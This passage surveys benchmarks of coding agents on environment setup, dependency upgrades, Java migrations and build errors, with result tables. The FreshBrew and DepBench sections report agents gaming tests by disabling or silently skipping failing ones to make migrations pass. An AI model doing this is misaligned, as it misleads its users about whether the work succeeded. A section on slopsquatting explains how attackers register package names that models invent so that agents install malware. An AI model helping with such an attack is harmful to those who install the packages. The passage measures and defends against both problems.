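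The headline ratio of 13.5 is the average of the last column. The text describes an average Java project with 2.2 declared packages and 20.8 installed, which matches one set of figures, and a typical Python project with 3 declared and 37 installed, which matches the other. Vangala and colleagues suggest that their JavaScript analysis may have captured only direct dependencies, which would explain the ratio of 1.0. Java has the highest ratio in both sets, but the sizes of the ratios are not reliable.

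The paper treats the gap between declared and loaded packages as a serious reproducibility problem, but a large gap isn't a mistake by the agent. Package managers are supposed to fetch transitive packages, and the Python projects that ran also loaded many packages that no agent had declared. The gap matters mainly when no lock file fixes the versions of the undeclared packages.

### Setting up existing repositories

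When an agent sets up an existing project, it has to work out what other people's code needs. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 329 Python repositories and 665 Java or Kotlin repositories. It excludes projects that a simple fixed script could set up (62 in Python and 309 in Java or Kotlin), so it contains only the harder cases.

The agent has to produce a shell script, which the benchmark runs in a new container. For Python, the tool pyright then reads the code without running it and lists every import whose package is missing. The attempt fails if there is even one such import in the codebase. For Java and Kotlin, the project has to compile.

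The best agent, which let GPT-4o run commands one after another, set up 6.7% of the Python repositories and 29.5% of the others. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The Python standard is also very strict. Even scripts written by experts met it on only 66.7% of a sample of 30 repositories, compared with 10% for the best automated method.

The Python check is strict, but it can also pass an environment that doesn't work, because the tool never runs the code. According to Matter, the SetupX study found that 90% of repositories passed the static check but only 38% passed when the packages were imported. A package can be on disk and still fail to load, for instance because a system library is missing.

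Agents have since improved a great deal. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on 100 of EnvBench's Python repositories, Claude Code scored 73% and SetupX scored 92%, both running Qwen3.5-Plus. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers selected the repositories differently and had language models inspect each finished setup.

SetupBench, a 2025 benchmark of 93 tasks, includes tasks such as installing packages, preparing databases and starting background services on a fresh Linux system. On its 54 repository tasks, Li and colleagues report success rates of 46.3% for an earlier agent and 70.4% for their own. Each task ends with one command that either prints a success message or doesn't, so these scores do not show at which stage the other attempts failed.

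### Diagnosing an error and repairing it

An agent can fail to fix a setup because it misunderstands the problem, or because it understands the problem but can't correct it. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EnConda-Bench, a benchmark built to measure these two kinds of failure separately.

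The researchers started with 323 repositories whose README files gave correct setup instructions. They then used language models to insert mistakes, such as a wrong package name, an unsupported Python version, or an instruction to install packages before creating the environment that should contain them. They checked that a script following the altered instructions failed. The final set has 4,201 README files with 9,471 errors, and most files have one or two.

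The benchmark scores four things: whether the agent names the right type of error, describes the error correctly, proposes a correct repair, and produces a script that builds a working environment. The first score, F1, combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the agent reports. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, in percent:

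| Agent framework | Error type (F1) | Correct description | Correct repair | Working environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one direct answer) | 50.8 | 45.1 | 28.5 | 3.1 |
| OpenHands | 60.1 | 54.2 | 36.1 | 10.6 |
| Repo2Run | 60.6 | 52.2 | 47.3 | 22.9 |

OpenHands and Repo2Run diagnosed errors about equally well, but Repo2Run proposed more correct repairs and produced a working environment more than twice as often. For this model, at least, the difference between the two frameworks arose after diagnosis. In their ICLR 2026 presentation, Kuang and colleagues likewise conclude that agents have a basic ability to locate errors but use feedback poorly and often produce ineffective repairs.

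The last drop in the table occurs partly because repairs are counted per error, while a working environment requires every error in the README to be fixed. If an agent repairs 47.3% of errors and each repair is independent, it will fix both errors in a two-error file about 22% of the time, close to Repo2Run's 22.9%. Kuang and colleagues cite multiple errors as one important reason for the low success rates. They also found that some agents proposed the right fix but left it out of the final script, or introduced new errors.

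Models were also unreliable at diagnosing errors. Without an agent framework, GPT-4.1 reported 90.6% of the real errors, but only a third of the errors it reported were real. Models recognised mistakes in commands more easily than wrong file paths, which they could confirm only by looking through the repository. They also put many specific errors in the "other" category, which is little help to the user.

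Models inserted the errors, so the results may not fully apply to mistakes that people make. Human experts rated the tasks about as difficult as those in benchmarks of real repositories, but tasks of similar difficulty can still contain different kinds of mistakes.

### Dependency failures in Java migrations

In SCARFBENCH, the agent must rewrite the manifest to replace one framework's libraries with another's. Pavuluri and colleagues report what share of each agent's build failures came from dependency resolution.

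| Agent | Small applications | Whole applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52% | 35% |
| Gemini CLI | 27% | 16% |
| Codex | 27% | 11% |
| OpenCode | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen CLI | 40% | 18% |

For every agent, dependency errors make up a smaller share of build failures on whole applications than on small ones. Broken project structure, such as a missing module, makes up 20% to 28% of build failures on whole applications, compared with 4% to 9% on small ones, so the lower share of dependency errors doesn't mean that dependencies are easier there.

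OpenCode's 79% stands out. It would equal about 22% of all its attempts on small applications if it applies to the runs with migration guides, and about 62% if it applies to the runs without them. Only 1% of OpenCode's build failures on these applications were compilation errors, but this is not evidence that its code was good, because Maven does not compile a project if it cannot fetch the project's libraries.

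The category combines two problems. In one, the manifest requests a version that nobody published, which is normally the agent's mistake. In the other, Maven cannot reach the server that holds the libraries, which may be due to a wrong server address written by the agent or to the test environment's network. Pavuluri and colleagues excluded transient errors, which should remove brief outages but not a connection that is blocked throughout. The reported shares are therefore an upper limit on the share of build failures caused by agents choosing wrong libraries or versions.

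### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the agent can look for the right package. But an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code under it. The installation then succeeds, so the agent gets no error to react to.

This attack is known as slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the nonexistent package names they generate, and registers some of them. Anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. When a model later suggests one of these names and a user installs it, the package manager downloads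 the attacker's package. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that if a coding agent installs the package, the malicious code may run in the agent's environment, where it can steal data or open network connections.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) contains the most recent measurements of how often models mention packages that do not exist. It repeats a study of 2024 models by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, using the same questions on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In the older study, an average of 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

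Among the newer models, the rate of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models may have caught up with commercial ones. The best commercial models have hardly improved, since GPT-4 Turbo already had a rate of 3.6% in the older study. All five models invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript.

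Invented packages are hard to count because a Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another. The OpenCV image library, for example, installs as `opencv-python`, but programs import it as `cv2`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct import statements as invented packages. The November 2026 version corrects this and checks every name against the live registries, which lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

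All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are especially attractive to an attacker because registering one could reach users of several companies' models. About half differ from a real package's name by one character. However, attackers cannot register all of them, because four belong to a section of npm that only one organisation can use, and PyPI blocks some names.

Within roughly six months, people had registered only 25 (about 1%) of the 2,282 package names the models invented, and at least one of those 25 packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

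These rates come from single answers by models without tools. An agent that searches the registry before installing could avoid many invented names, and one that tries to install a nonexistent package will usually notice. But once an attacker has registered an invented name, checking that the package exists gives no protection.

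## Upgrading dependencies and adapting the code that uses them

An upgrade can install without an error and still break the program, because the package manager does not check whether the project's code works with the new version. Someone then has to adapt the code.

By a common convention, a change in the first number of a library's version, as from 8.1 to 10.3, means that existing code may stop working, while smaller changes should be safe. Library authors often break this convention. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study of more than 22,000 Maven packages in which about a third of all releases contained a breaking change, whether or not the version number indicated one.

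### How an upgrade breaks working code

js-wacz, a tool for packaging web archives, uses a JavaScript library called glob to find files whose names match a pattern. Dependabot, a bot that proposes dependency upgrades on GitHub, proposed moving js-wacz from glob 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, use this upgrade as an example. The affected code looked like this:

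```js
import glob from 'glob'

for (const file of glob.sync(path)) {
```

The first line imports glob's default export, which is what a program gets when it doesn't ask for a particular part of a library. Version 10 has no default export. npm installs it without an error, because nothing is wrong with the package, but Node stops as soon as it tries to load this file. A human contributor repaired the code by importing a specific function:

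```js
import { globSync } from 'glob'

for (const file of globSync(path)) {
```

The project's test file used `glob.sync` too, so the contributor had to change it as well.

The same version of a library can break a program on one system and not on another. Roucariès's patch *Reexport default* (2025) restored the default export in the copy of glob that Debian Linux distributes, to "Allow smooth upgrade". The old js-wacz import should therefore load with Debian's copy and fail with npm's.

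Between versions 8 and 10, glob also began to return "." instead of an empty string when a search matches the current directory. Unlike a missing export, this change might not produce an error. A program that checks for the empty string would still load and run but mishandle that result.

Upgrades can also change types or build requirements. Version 1.0 of a Go library for GitLab changed its identifiers from `int` to `int64`, and the Go compiler does not let a program mix the two types. Spring Boot 3.0 needs Java 17. Maven will download the library even for a project that still uses Java 8, and the compiler will then reject the library's files.

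These changes usually prevent the code from compiling, so an agent has an error message to work from. A change in behaviour is harder to notice because only a test of that behaviour will fail. Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated upgrade had passed its safety checks but failed after deployment.

### How DepBench selects its tasks

Luo and colleagues published DepBench, a benchmark of dependency upgrades, in August 2026 and later revised it. They collected 4,660 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that bots such as Dependabot had opened and maintainers had accepted. In each one, people had changed the source code or tests after the bot changed the dependency's version. A bot could not complete these upgrades alone, so scores on them are weak evidence of how well agents handle routine upgrades.

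A real pull request often mixes several kinds of change. Luo and colleagues split each one into three parts by the files it touched: the manifest and lock file (m), the developers' repair of the source code (c), and the changes to the tests (t). They then ran the project's installation, build and tests in four states, starting from the original project (b).

| State | Required result | What happens in js-wacz |
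|---|---|---|
| b | Pass | The old code works with glob 8 |
| b + m + t | Fail | The old code cannot import glob 10 |
| b + m + c + t | Pass | The repaired code works with glob 10 |
| b + c + t | Fail | The repaired code needs `globSync`, which glob 8 lacks |

Running the original project excludes projects that were already broken. Applying the upgrade without the repair excludes upgrades that need no source code changes, since those would pass. Running the project with everything applied confirms that the task has a solution and that the environment works. Applying the repair without the upgrade excludes repairs unrelated to the new version, such as an ordinary bug fix. It also prevents an agent from passing by copying the developers' repair and leaving the old version in place.

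Only 203 candidates (4.4%) became tasks. They cover five package ecosystems: 68 tasks use npm or yarn (JavaScript), 65 Maven, 40 Go, 20 Cargo (Rust) and 10 Python.

The check has a gap because it never runs the upgraded project with its original tests. Luo and colleagues mention projects that raise their own version number during an upgrade and have a test for it. They present the four runs as protection against such cases, but such a task could still pass the check. The upgrade alone would fail because the project's version number was old, and the repair alone would fail if it used any function found only in the new library. An agent could then adapt the code correctly and still fail because it had not guessed the new version number.

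### Results by model and agent framework

Each agent gets the original project and an instruction to perform the upgrade. It has 60 minutes to edit the manifest, install the new version and repair the code. It may read the library's documentation, but it cannot open the original pull request or see the new tests, which the grading software adds afterwards.

Luo and colleagues tested three models from 2026, each in up to four agent frameworks, including GitHub's Copilot CLI. Each combination attempted all 203 tasks once, and the table shows how many it solved.

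| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 (49.3%) | 99 (48.8%) | 81 (39.9%) | 70 (34.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 (43.3%) | – | 79 (38.9%) | 84 (41.4%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 (28.1%) | – | 53 (26.1%) | 57 (28.1%) |

With GPT-5.5, the choice of framework made a difference of 30 tasks, or nearly 15 percentage points. This is too large to be chance, but the one-task difference between Copilot CLI and Codex is not meaningful. The choice of framework mattered less for Claude Opus 4.8, where the range was 9 tasks, and hardly at all for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

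The framework even changes which model looks best. GPT-5.5 solved 12 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 in Copilot CLI, but 14 fewer in Claude Code. This may be partly because Anthropic develops Claude Code for its own models. The combinations also differed in settings such as how much reasoning the model did, so the results don't isolate the framework's effect.

More time would probably not have helped the agents much. In an earlier version of the paper, they had only 30 minutes, and the ten combinations solved 752 tasks in total. With 60 minutes they solved 768, though other details of the runs may have changed too.

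### Why agents failed to complete upgrades

Luo and colleagues used language models to label the causes of the 1,262 unsuccessful runs from the ten combinations. The most common label was incomplete migration (36.5%), where the agent updates only some of the affected code. The next most common were wrong output (31.5%), where the changed program runs but doesn't behave as the hidden tests require, and wrong diagnosis (28.6%), where the agent misunderstands why the upgrade broke the program.

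A run can have several labels, so these percentages overlap. The earlier version of the paper used its own set of runs and assigned one main cause to each failure, so it better indicates how often the installation or build was the main obstacle. The figures are percentages of each combination's failures.

| Main cause | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Copilot CLI, GPT-5.5 | Copilot CLI, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
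| Incomplete migration | 30% | 34% | 48% |
| Wrong output | 24% | 27% | 5% |
| Compilation error or inconsistent names | 13% | 11% | 6% |
| No upgrade attempted | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| Run ended with an exception | 8% | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 7% | 11% | 3% |
| Failed installation or build | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Gave up or ran out of budget | 1% | 2% | 17% |
| Tampered with tests | 0% | 1% | 3% |

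Most of these agents installed the new version but then failed to adapt the code, and few failed at installation. The stronger model left fewer migrations incomplete, but a larger share of its failures were programs that ran but gave the wrong result.

Wrong diagnosis is much rarer here than in the revised figures, probably because many agents that misunderstood the problem also left the migration incomplete. Under the one-cause rule, those runs were counted only as incomplete migrations.

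#### Two upgrades that failed the hidden tests

One of the paper's main examples of an incomplete migration involves the GitLab library mentioned above. In one run, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 correctly worked out that the identifiers had changed from `int` to `int64`. It updated part of the code but left one function returning a list of `int`. The hidden test compared that list with a list of `int64` and failed, even though both lists contained the same number.

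It is debatable whether this was a mistake. According to the library's migration guide, developers can either adopt `int64` or convert the values back to `int`. Go never converts between the two automatically, so Copilot's code must have converted the values explicitly to compile. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, the program would behave the same either way, but the hidden test accepts only the choice the project's developers made.

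The other example is ArcadeDB, a database that supports the query language Gremlin. Before the upgrade, adding one to the largest long integer returned a result, but in the new version of the Gremlin engine it causes an overflow error. Codex and Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.5, added code that kept the old behaviour, and both failed a hidden test that requires the error.

These failures were easier to avoid because the engine's upgrade guide lists the change. But an agent told only to upgrade a library has to guess whether users want the old results or the new ones. Luo and colleagues treat the developers' decision as correct. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but some failed runs may contain upgrades that another maintainer would have accepted, and they do not estimate how many.

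### What makes an upgrade hard

Difficulty varies widely between ecosystems. The available breakdown comes from the earlier runs, in which Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 solved 99 tasks, almost the same number as in the revised results. It solved 44 of the 65 Maven tasks (68%), 19 of the 40 Go tasks (48%), 28 of the 68 JavaScript tasks (41%) and only 2 of the 20 Rust tasks (10%). It also solved 6 of the 10 Python tasks, but that sample is very small.

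Luo and colleagues suggest that agents do better when a strict build system exposes the incompatibilities. This fits the gap between the Java and JavaScript results, because plain JavaScript, like Python, has no compiler to report a call to a removed function. But strictness can't be the whole explanation, because agents do poorly on Rust, whose compiler is at least as strict as Java's. Luo and colleagues attribute the poor Rust results to changes involving macros (code that generates other code) and traits (which define what operations a type supports). An error in either can be hard to trace to its source.

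Upgrades are also harder when their effects spread through the project. When one project in DepBench moved from version 3 to version 4 of OpenAI's library, it had to change how it created a client and how it requested an answer. The hidden test uses a mock version 4 client, so correcting the import alone is not enough. In other tasks, the agent has to update wrapper functions, generated files, or the expected output of tests. A search for the old function's name may miss these places.

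The four frameworks running GPT-5.5 often solved different tasks. In the earlier runs, all four solved 50 tasks, none solved 77, and between one and three solved the remaining 76. At least one framework solved each of 126 tasks (62%), considerably more than any framework solved alone. This shows that many failed upgrades were within the model's ability, but not that the frameworks have different strengths, because part of the gain comes from having four attempts at each task. Luo and colleagues later gave the two best combinations a written upgrade procedure, which also raised their scores.

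### The criticism of BeyondSWE's upgrade tasks

*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that includes 178 upgrade tasks from 120 Python repositories. Luo and colleagues examined these tasks before building DepBench, but they give the number of tasks as 120, apparently confusing it with the number of repositories. The new library version is already installed in the container, so the agent only has to adapt the code. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4 and a prompt that encouraged web searches, solved 48.6% of these tasks. With its default prompt it solved 44.4%.

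Luo and colleagues object that some of these tasks may not be about upgrades. They cite a task from openbench, a tool for testing language models, whose original pull request reorganised the scoring of multiple-choice questions and fixed a bug in it. They also argue that task descriptions based on a finished pull request can reveal the repair. Finally, they call for tests that fail after the upgrade and pass once the code is repaired.

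Chen and colleagues do not appear to have answered this criticism, but their paper describes several safeguards. Four software engineers checked that each task was a genuine migration. The researchers instructed the language model that wrote the descriptions not to reveal the solution, internal function names or line numbers. They also ran the tests five times to confirm that the tests failed before the developers' patch and passed after it.

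BeyondSWE therefore already has the kind of test that Luo and colleagues call for, but it lacks a run with the old version of the library. A test for an ordinary bug also fails before the patch and passes after it, whichever version is installed, so these tests cannot distinguish a bug fix from an upgrade repair. The four engineers and the model that filtered the candidates had to make that distinction, and they seem to have got it wrong in the openbench case.

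Chen and colleagues print a sample task that gives some support to the objection about descriptions. The agent has to adapt a program to version 1.0 of OpenAI's library, and the description covers the current failures and the compatibility requirements. An agent in DepBench would have to discover these for itself. But developers who ask an agent for help often paste in the error messages, so BeyondSWE's descriptions may be closer to some real requests.

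Luo and colleagues give only one example of a mislabelled task and don't say how many there are. Their audit is a good reason to check the other tasks, but it doesn't show that BeyondSWE's scores are very inaccurate.

BeyondSWE also provides some evidence on whether looking up what changed helps agents. When Chen and colleagues added web search to OpenHands, five of the eight models in their main comparison solved more upgrade tasks and three solved fewer. The largest gain was 5 percentage points. One problem is that agents find advice for the wrong version. In one task, an agent assumed that a project with an old version of the Django web framework used version 5.2. It changed a setup method to suit that version, and the project's tests failed. The agent had not checked the installed version, which was recorded in the project's files.

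### Moving Java projects to a newer Java

A program also depends on the language version it runs on. Upgrading Java often requires upgrading a project's libraries, because old libraries may rely on internal parts of Java that later versions removed or restricted. FreshBrew tests whether agents can move projects from Java 8 to Java 17 or 21.

May and colleagues started with the 30,000 most popular Maven projects on GitHub. Of these, 6,554 built and passed their tests on Java 8, and 1,746 of those failed on Java 17. They kept only projects whose tests execute at least half of the code and whose licences allow reuse, which left 228. The results therefore apply to fairly well-tested public projects that need changes to run on Java 17, and many are probably libraries rather than complete applications.

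#### Guarding against removed tests

An agent can make a project pass its tests by removing the ones that fail. The prompt in FreshBrew forbids agents from deleting tests or commenting them out, but some agents disabled tests in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash configured Maven to skip two failing tests in one project. In another, GPT-4.1 changed a test to skip silently on newer versions of Java.

To catch this, May and colleagues also measure line coverage, the percentage of the program's lines that run during the tests. A migration counts as successful only if the project compiles, its original tests pass, and coverage falls by no more than 5 percentage points. They chose this limit after examining 50 attempts. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, while drops of more than 5 points consistently came from attempts they classified as cheating.

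Many of the cheating attempts also lowered test coverage by less than 5 points, so the reported success rates probably still include some of them. Deleting a whole module together with its tests might not lower coverage much either, since the deleted lines no longer count towards the total.

The coverage rule can also catch failures that involve no cheating. When o3-mini migrated a project built on the Spring framework, one of the program's main components no longer loaded. The program caught the error and only logged it, so the test passed, but coverage dropped because the component's code never ran.

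*TimeMachine-bench* (Fujii, Morishita and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Python projects whose tests began to fail after dependency updates. It too found false fixes that exploited low test coverage.

#### Pass rates and types of failure

The table shows results for the move to Java 17, with one attempt per project. The last three columns, calculated from the published pass rates, give the share of all projects lost at each check.

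| Model or tool | Success | Lost at compilation | Lost at tests | Lost at coverage check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3% | 20.2% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 23.2% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 36.0% | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 47.8% | 15.3% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.7% | 44.1% | 42.2% | 3.0% |
| OpenRewrite | 7.0% | 45.6% | 47.4% | 0% |

OpenRewrite applies rules that experts wrote in advance, rather than using an AI model. May and colleagues note that its makers did not intend it to complete migrations alone. It got more than half of the projects to compile, about as many as o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but very few of those projects passed their tests.

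Without the coverage check, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate would have been 63.2% instead of 52.3%. About one in six of its apparent successes failed the check, as did about one in four of o3-mini's. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pass rates are out of date, but the correction is large enough to justify caution about any upgrade score that relies on tests the agent can change. DepBench avoids much of this problem by adding its own tests after the agent finishes.

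Moving directly to Java 21 was slightly harder for most models. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 49.8% and GPT-4.1 to 44.2%, while o3-mini dropped to 4.5%. The agent framework again affected the results, as Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 37.2% of the Java 21 migrations in Google's Agent Development Kit.

May and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the last ten steps of each failed attempt to upgrade to Java 17 and choose one cause. They checked 20 of its decisions and agreed with 19. More than 70% of DeepSeek-V3's failures came from the agent's own behaviour, such as repeating the same steps or inventing commands. GPT-4.1 failed mostly because of incompatible Java functions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures were split more evenly among agent behaviour, incompatible functions and dependency conflicts.

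An agent's last ten steps may show only a late effect of an earlier mistake, such as choosing an unsuitable library version. The categories are therefore better evidence of what stopped each model than of what it first did wrong.

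## Compilation and build-tool errors

A compilation error is one of the easier failures for an agent to repair. The message usually appears soon after the mistake and names a file and a line, while a service that fails to start may produce only a timeout. Agents still get stuck on compilation errors, either because the repair may belong somewhere other than the line named or because they understand the error but can't fix it.

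### What the compiler and the build tool check

The compiler checks types as well as whether imports and names exist. If the agent working on the notes service passes a `Note` object to a PDF function that takes text, Java's compiler stops with the error "incompatible types: Note cannot be converted to String" and gives the line number. It does not check whether the finished PDF will contain the right note.

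The build tool determines which code to compile, in what order, and which other programs to run. Large Maven projects consist of modules, each with its own manifest, and a parent manifest lists them. Maven does most of its work through plugins, small programs for jobs such as running tests or creating the JAR. If a module or plugin is missing, Maven often stops before it compiles any code.

C and C++ projects also need linking. The compiler translates each source file separately, and the linker then joins the pieces into one program. If no piece contains a function that the program calls, the linker reports an "undefined reference" error.

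The order of libraries in the link command can matter too. Suppose a program uses library A, and A uses library B. With static libraries, the usual Linux linker reads the list from left to right and takes from each library only the code needed so far, so `-lA -lB` works. With `-lB -lA`, the linker skips B because nothing needs it yet, and then cannot find the functions that A calls from B. The build fails even though every source file is correct and every library is installed.

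### Build errors after a change of framework

Besides dependency resolution, Pavuluri and colleagues count three kinds of build error in SCARFBENCH's Java migrations: code compilation, project structure and Maven plugins.

The compilation errors often involve names that existed in the old framework. One migrated application streams fund prices to a browser, and its build stopped with this message:

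```
error: cannot find symbol
@ServerEndpoint("/dukeetf")
symbol: class ServerEndpoint
```

`ServerEndpoint` marks a class that handles two-way connections with browsers. Pavuluri and colleagues attribute such errors to code that uses names the target framework does not provide. But the same message appears if the name is defined in an optional library that the agent left out of the manifest. The fix is then to add a few lines to `pom.xml`, even though the message points to a Java file.

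In another example, the compiler reported the error "reference to Path is ambiguous" because two imported packages each contained a class called `Path`. The agent can fix that error in the file where it appears.

The example of a project structure error comes from an application for managing sports leagues. The agent had merged some of the application's modules, so the parent manifest listed only `roster-common` and `roster-boot`. The build command still included a third module, and Maven stopped with "Could not find the selected project in the reactor: roster-ear". The reactor is the set of modules that Maven builds together.

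A typical plugin error is "No plugin found for prefix 'liberty'". The build command used "liberty" as the prefix for the plugin that controls the Open Liberty server. Maven could not resolve the prefix because the agent had not declared the plugin in the manifest.

The table shows each kind of error as a percentage of the agent's build failures. The remainder is dependency resolution.

| Agent | Compilation, small apps | Compilation, whole apps | Structure, small apps | Structure, whole apps | Plugins, small apps | Plugins, whole apps |
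|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17% | 9% | 8% | 26% | 23% | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 48% | 36% | 7% | 28% | 17% | 20% |
| Codex | 44% | 52% | 9% | 21% | 20% | 16% |
| OpenCode | 1% | 12% | 4% | 20% | 16% | 28% |
| Qwen CLI | 37% | 39% | 6% | 26% | 16% | 16% |

Compilation errors make up more than half of the build failures only for Codex on whole applications. Most of the failed builds therefore had no error in a particular line of source code. Their error messages usually name a missing library, module or plugin instead.

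The table also includes only the errors that remained when the agents finished, so it omits compilation errors that an agent fixed after reading the compiler's message. If compilation errors are the easiest to repair, they should be underrepresented here, so their modest shares are not evidence against the value of compiler messages.

As with dependency resolution, some of the plugin errors may not be the agent's fault. One example is a failure to download version 2.5 of Maven's standard clean plugin. That version exists, so the likely cause is a network problem.

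The guides raised build rates a great deal, perhaps partly because they included instructions to use compiler feedback. In the sample guide that Pavuluri and colleagues print, the agent must compile and fix errors until the build succeeds or no safe fix remains, and then finish by writing a report. The guide has no step for starting the application, whereas the longer prompt without guides required a running container and tests. The missing step may help explain why the guides improved builds much more than behaviour.

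### Compiling unfamiliar C and C++ projects

*Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can compile projects they have not worked on before. The researchers drew 385 C and C++ projects at random from GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Twelve graduate students spent about 150 hours in total trying to build them and succeeded with 148, which became the benchmark. The rest were for other operating systems, lacked essential files, had nothing meaningful to build, or had errors the students could not resolve.

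Each attempt starts in a new Ubuntu 22.04 container with few packages installed. The students listed the program files that a correct build of each project should produce. Under the strict standard, an attempt succeeds only if all the listed files exist.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best configuration produced at least one compiled file for 85.2% of projects, but all the expected files for only 67.6%. A failed build can leave intermediate files behind, or compile a bundled library but not the main program.

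The benchmark also allows a fairly direct test of how much error messages help. The table below gives strict success rates for three setups. In the first column, the model wrote all the build commands in one answer and never saw the result. In the second, Zhang and colleagues' own agent saw the output and could revise its commands. The third adds a language model that first searched the project's documentation for build instructions.

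| Model | One answer | With error messages | With error messages and documentation search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 38.5% | 53.0% |
| o3-mini | 33.1% | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 55.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.8% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 35.8% | 57.4% | 34.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 64.1% | 67.6% |

Error messages helped every model, by 8 to 27 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models was 7 points on their first answers and 26 points once they could see the errors, so the models differed much more in how well they corrected commands than in how well they first guessed them.

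The messages came from package managers and build tools as well as compilers, so the gain is not due to compiler messages alone. No matching experiment tested startup or behavioural errors, so the table cannot show that feedback is less useful at those stages. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

One case shows compiler feedback at its best. A project about ten years old used OpenCV, an image library that has since renamed some of its constants. The compiler reported that `CV_LOAD_IMAGE_COLOR` was not declared and listed the files and lines where it was used. The agent replaced the old name with the new one, `IMREAD_COLOR`, and the project compiled.

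#### Why the builds failed

Zhang and colleagues found that the most common cause of failure was a missing package or the wrong version. Agents often did not know which version an old project needed. An error about a missing function may show the function and the line, but not the last library version that included it.

Agents sometimes wrote nearly correct commands but put the options in the wrong order or used options that don't exist. The link-order mistakes described above are an example of wrong ordering, and an agent can easily misread them as a missing library.

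Agents also gave up too early. In one project, the agent ran CMake, a tool that prepares C and C++ builds, in a folder without a `CMakeLists.txt` file. CMake reported that the file was missing, but the agent did not look for it. It was in the `src` subfolder. Other agents failed with one build system and never tried the second one that the project supported.

The three complete runs with GPT-4o fit this explanation. The agent averaged 4.8 repair attempts per project in the run with the lowest strict success rate (45.6%), 6.9 in the middle run (54.7%) and 8.4 in the best run (58.8%). Three runs are too few to establish how much an extra attempt helps.

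How the agent uses those attempts probably matters too. In DeployBench, which tests whether agents can get published research code running, Wang and colleagues classified what agents did after a command failed. Agents read the logs or changed the command 53% of the time in successful runs and 36% in failed runs. They waited or repeated the command 41% of the time in successful runs and 57% in failed runs. These figures cover all kinds of commands, and the differences may arise because harder tasks leave agents with fewer good options.

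Builds can still fail when the agent has the right instructions. When Zhang and colleagues gave o3-mini the developers' own build instructions, its strict success rate was 68.2%, only 5 percentage points higher than with the documentation search.

### When the agent understands the error but cannot fix it

SILT, a data storage system from a 2011 research paper, is one of the tasks in DeployBench. Its code no longer compiles on a current machine, partly because it relies on an old version of TBB, a library for parallel programs. Later versions no longer include the atomic types that let several threads safely update the same value.

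GPT-5.4-Mini installed the dependencies, started the build and saw the errors. It corrected file paths and replaced some old types with newer ones, but the project still did not compile. The agent then stopped and reported partial success.

The standard C++ type works differently from the old TBB type, so each replacement causes new errors wherever the program uses the value. For example, the TBB type adds one to a counter with `fetch_and_increment()`, while the standard type uses `fetch_add(1)`.

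GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file, `fawnds/tbb/atomic.h`, that provides the old TBB functions but uses the standard type internally. The file has the same name as the header that TBB removed, which presumably let much of the old code stay unchanged. The agent also changed eight other source files. The program compiled and passed the hidden check.

Both models could see which names were missing, so the quality of the error messages does not explain the different results. GPT-5.4-Mini handled each error as a separate edit, while GPT-5.3-Codex dealt with their common cause. This is one task with one run per model, but it shows why a list of exact error locations can also lead an agent to make many small repairs instead of addressing the cause.

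### When the log hides the cause

A build can produce thousands of lines of output, and the last error is often caused by an earlier one. In one Build-Bench project, Git refused to download some nested repositories because the current user did not own the folder. The commands continued anyway, and the build ended with "No rule to make target 'install'". An agent that reacts only to this last message will look for an installation rule instead of fixing the ownership problem.

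In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (April 2026), Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel found the same problem. Their 35 tasks combine seven analysis tools, such as bug finders and profilers, with ten C, C++ and Java projects. The agent has to install the tool, build the project if necessary, and produce a real analysis of the project. The researchers tested four agents with four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

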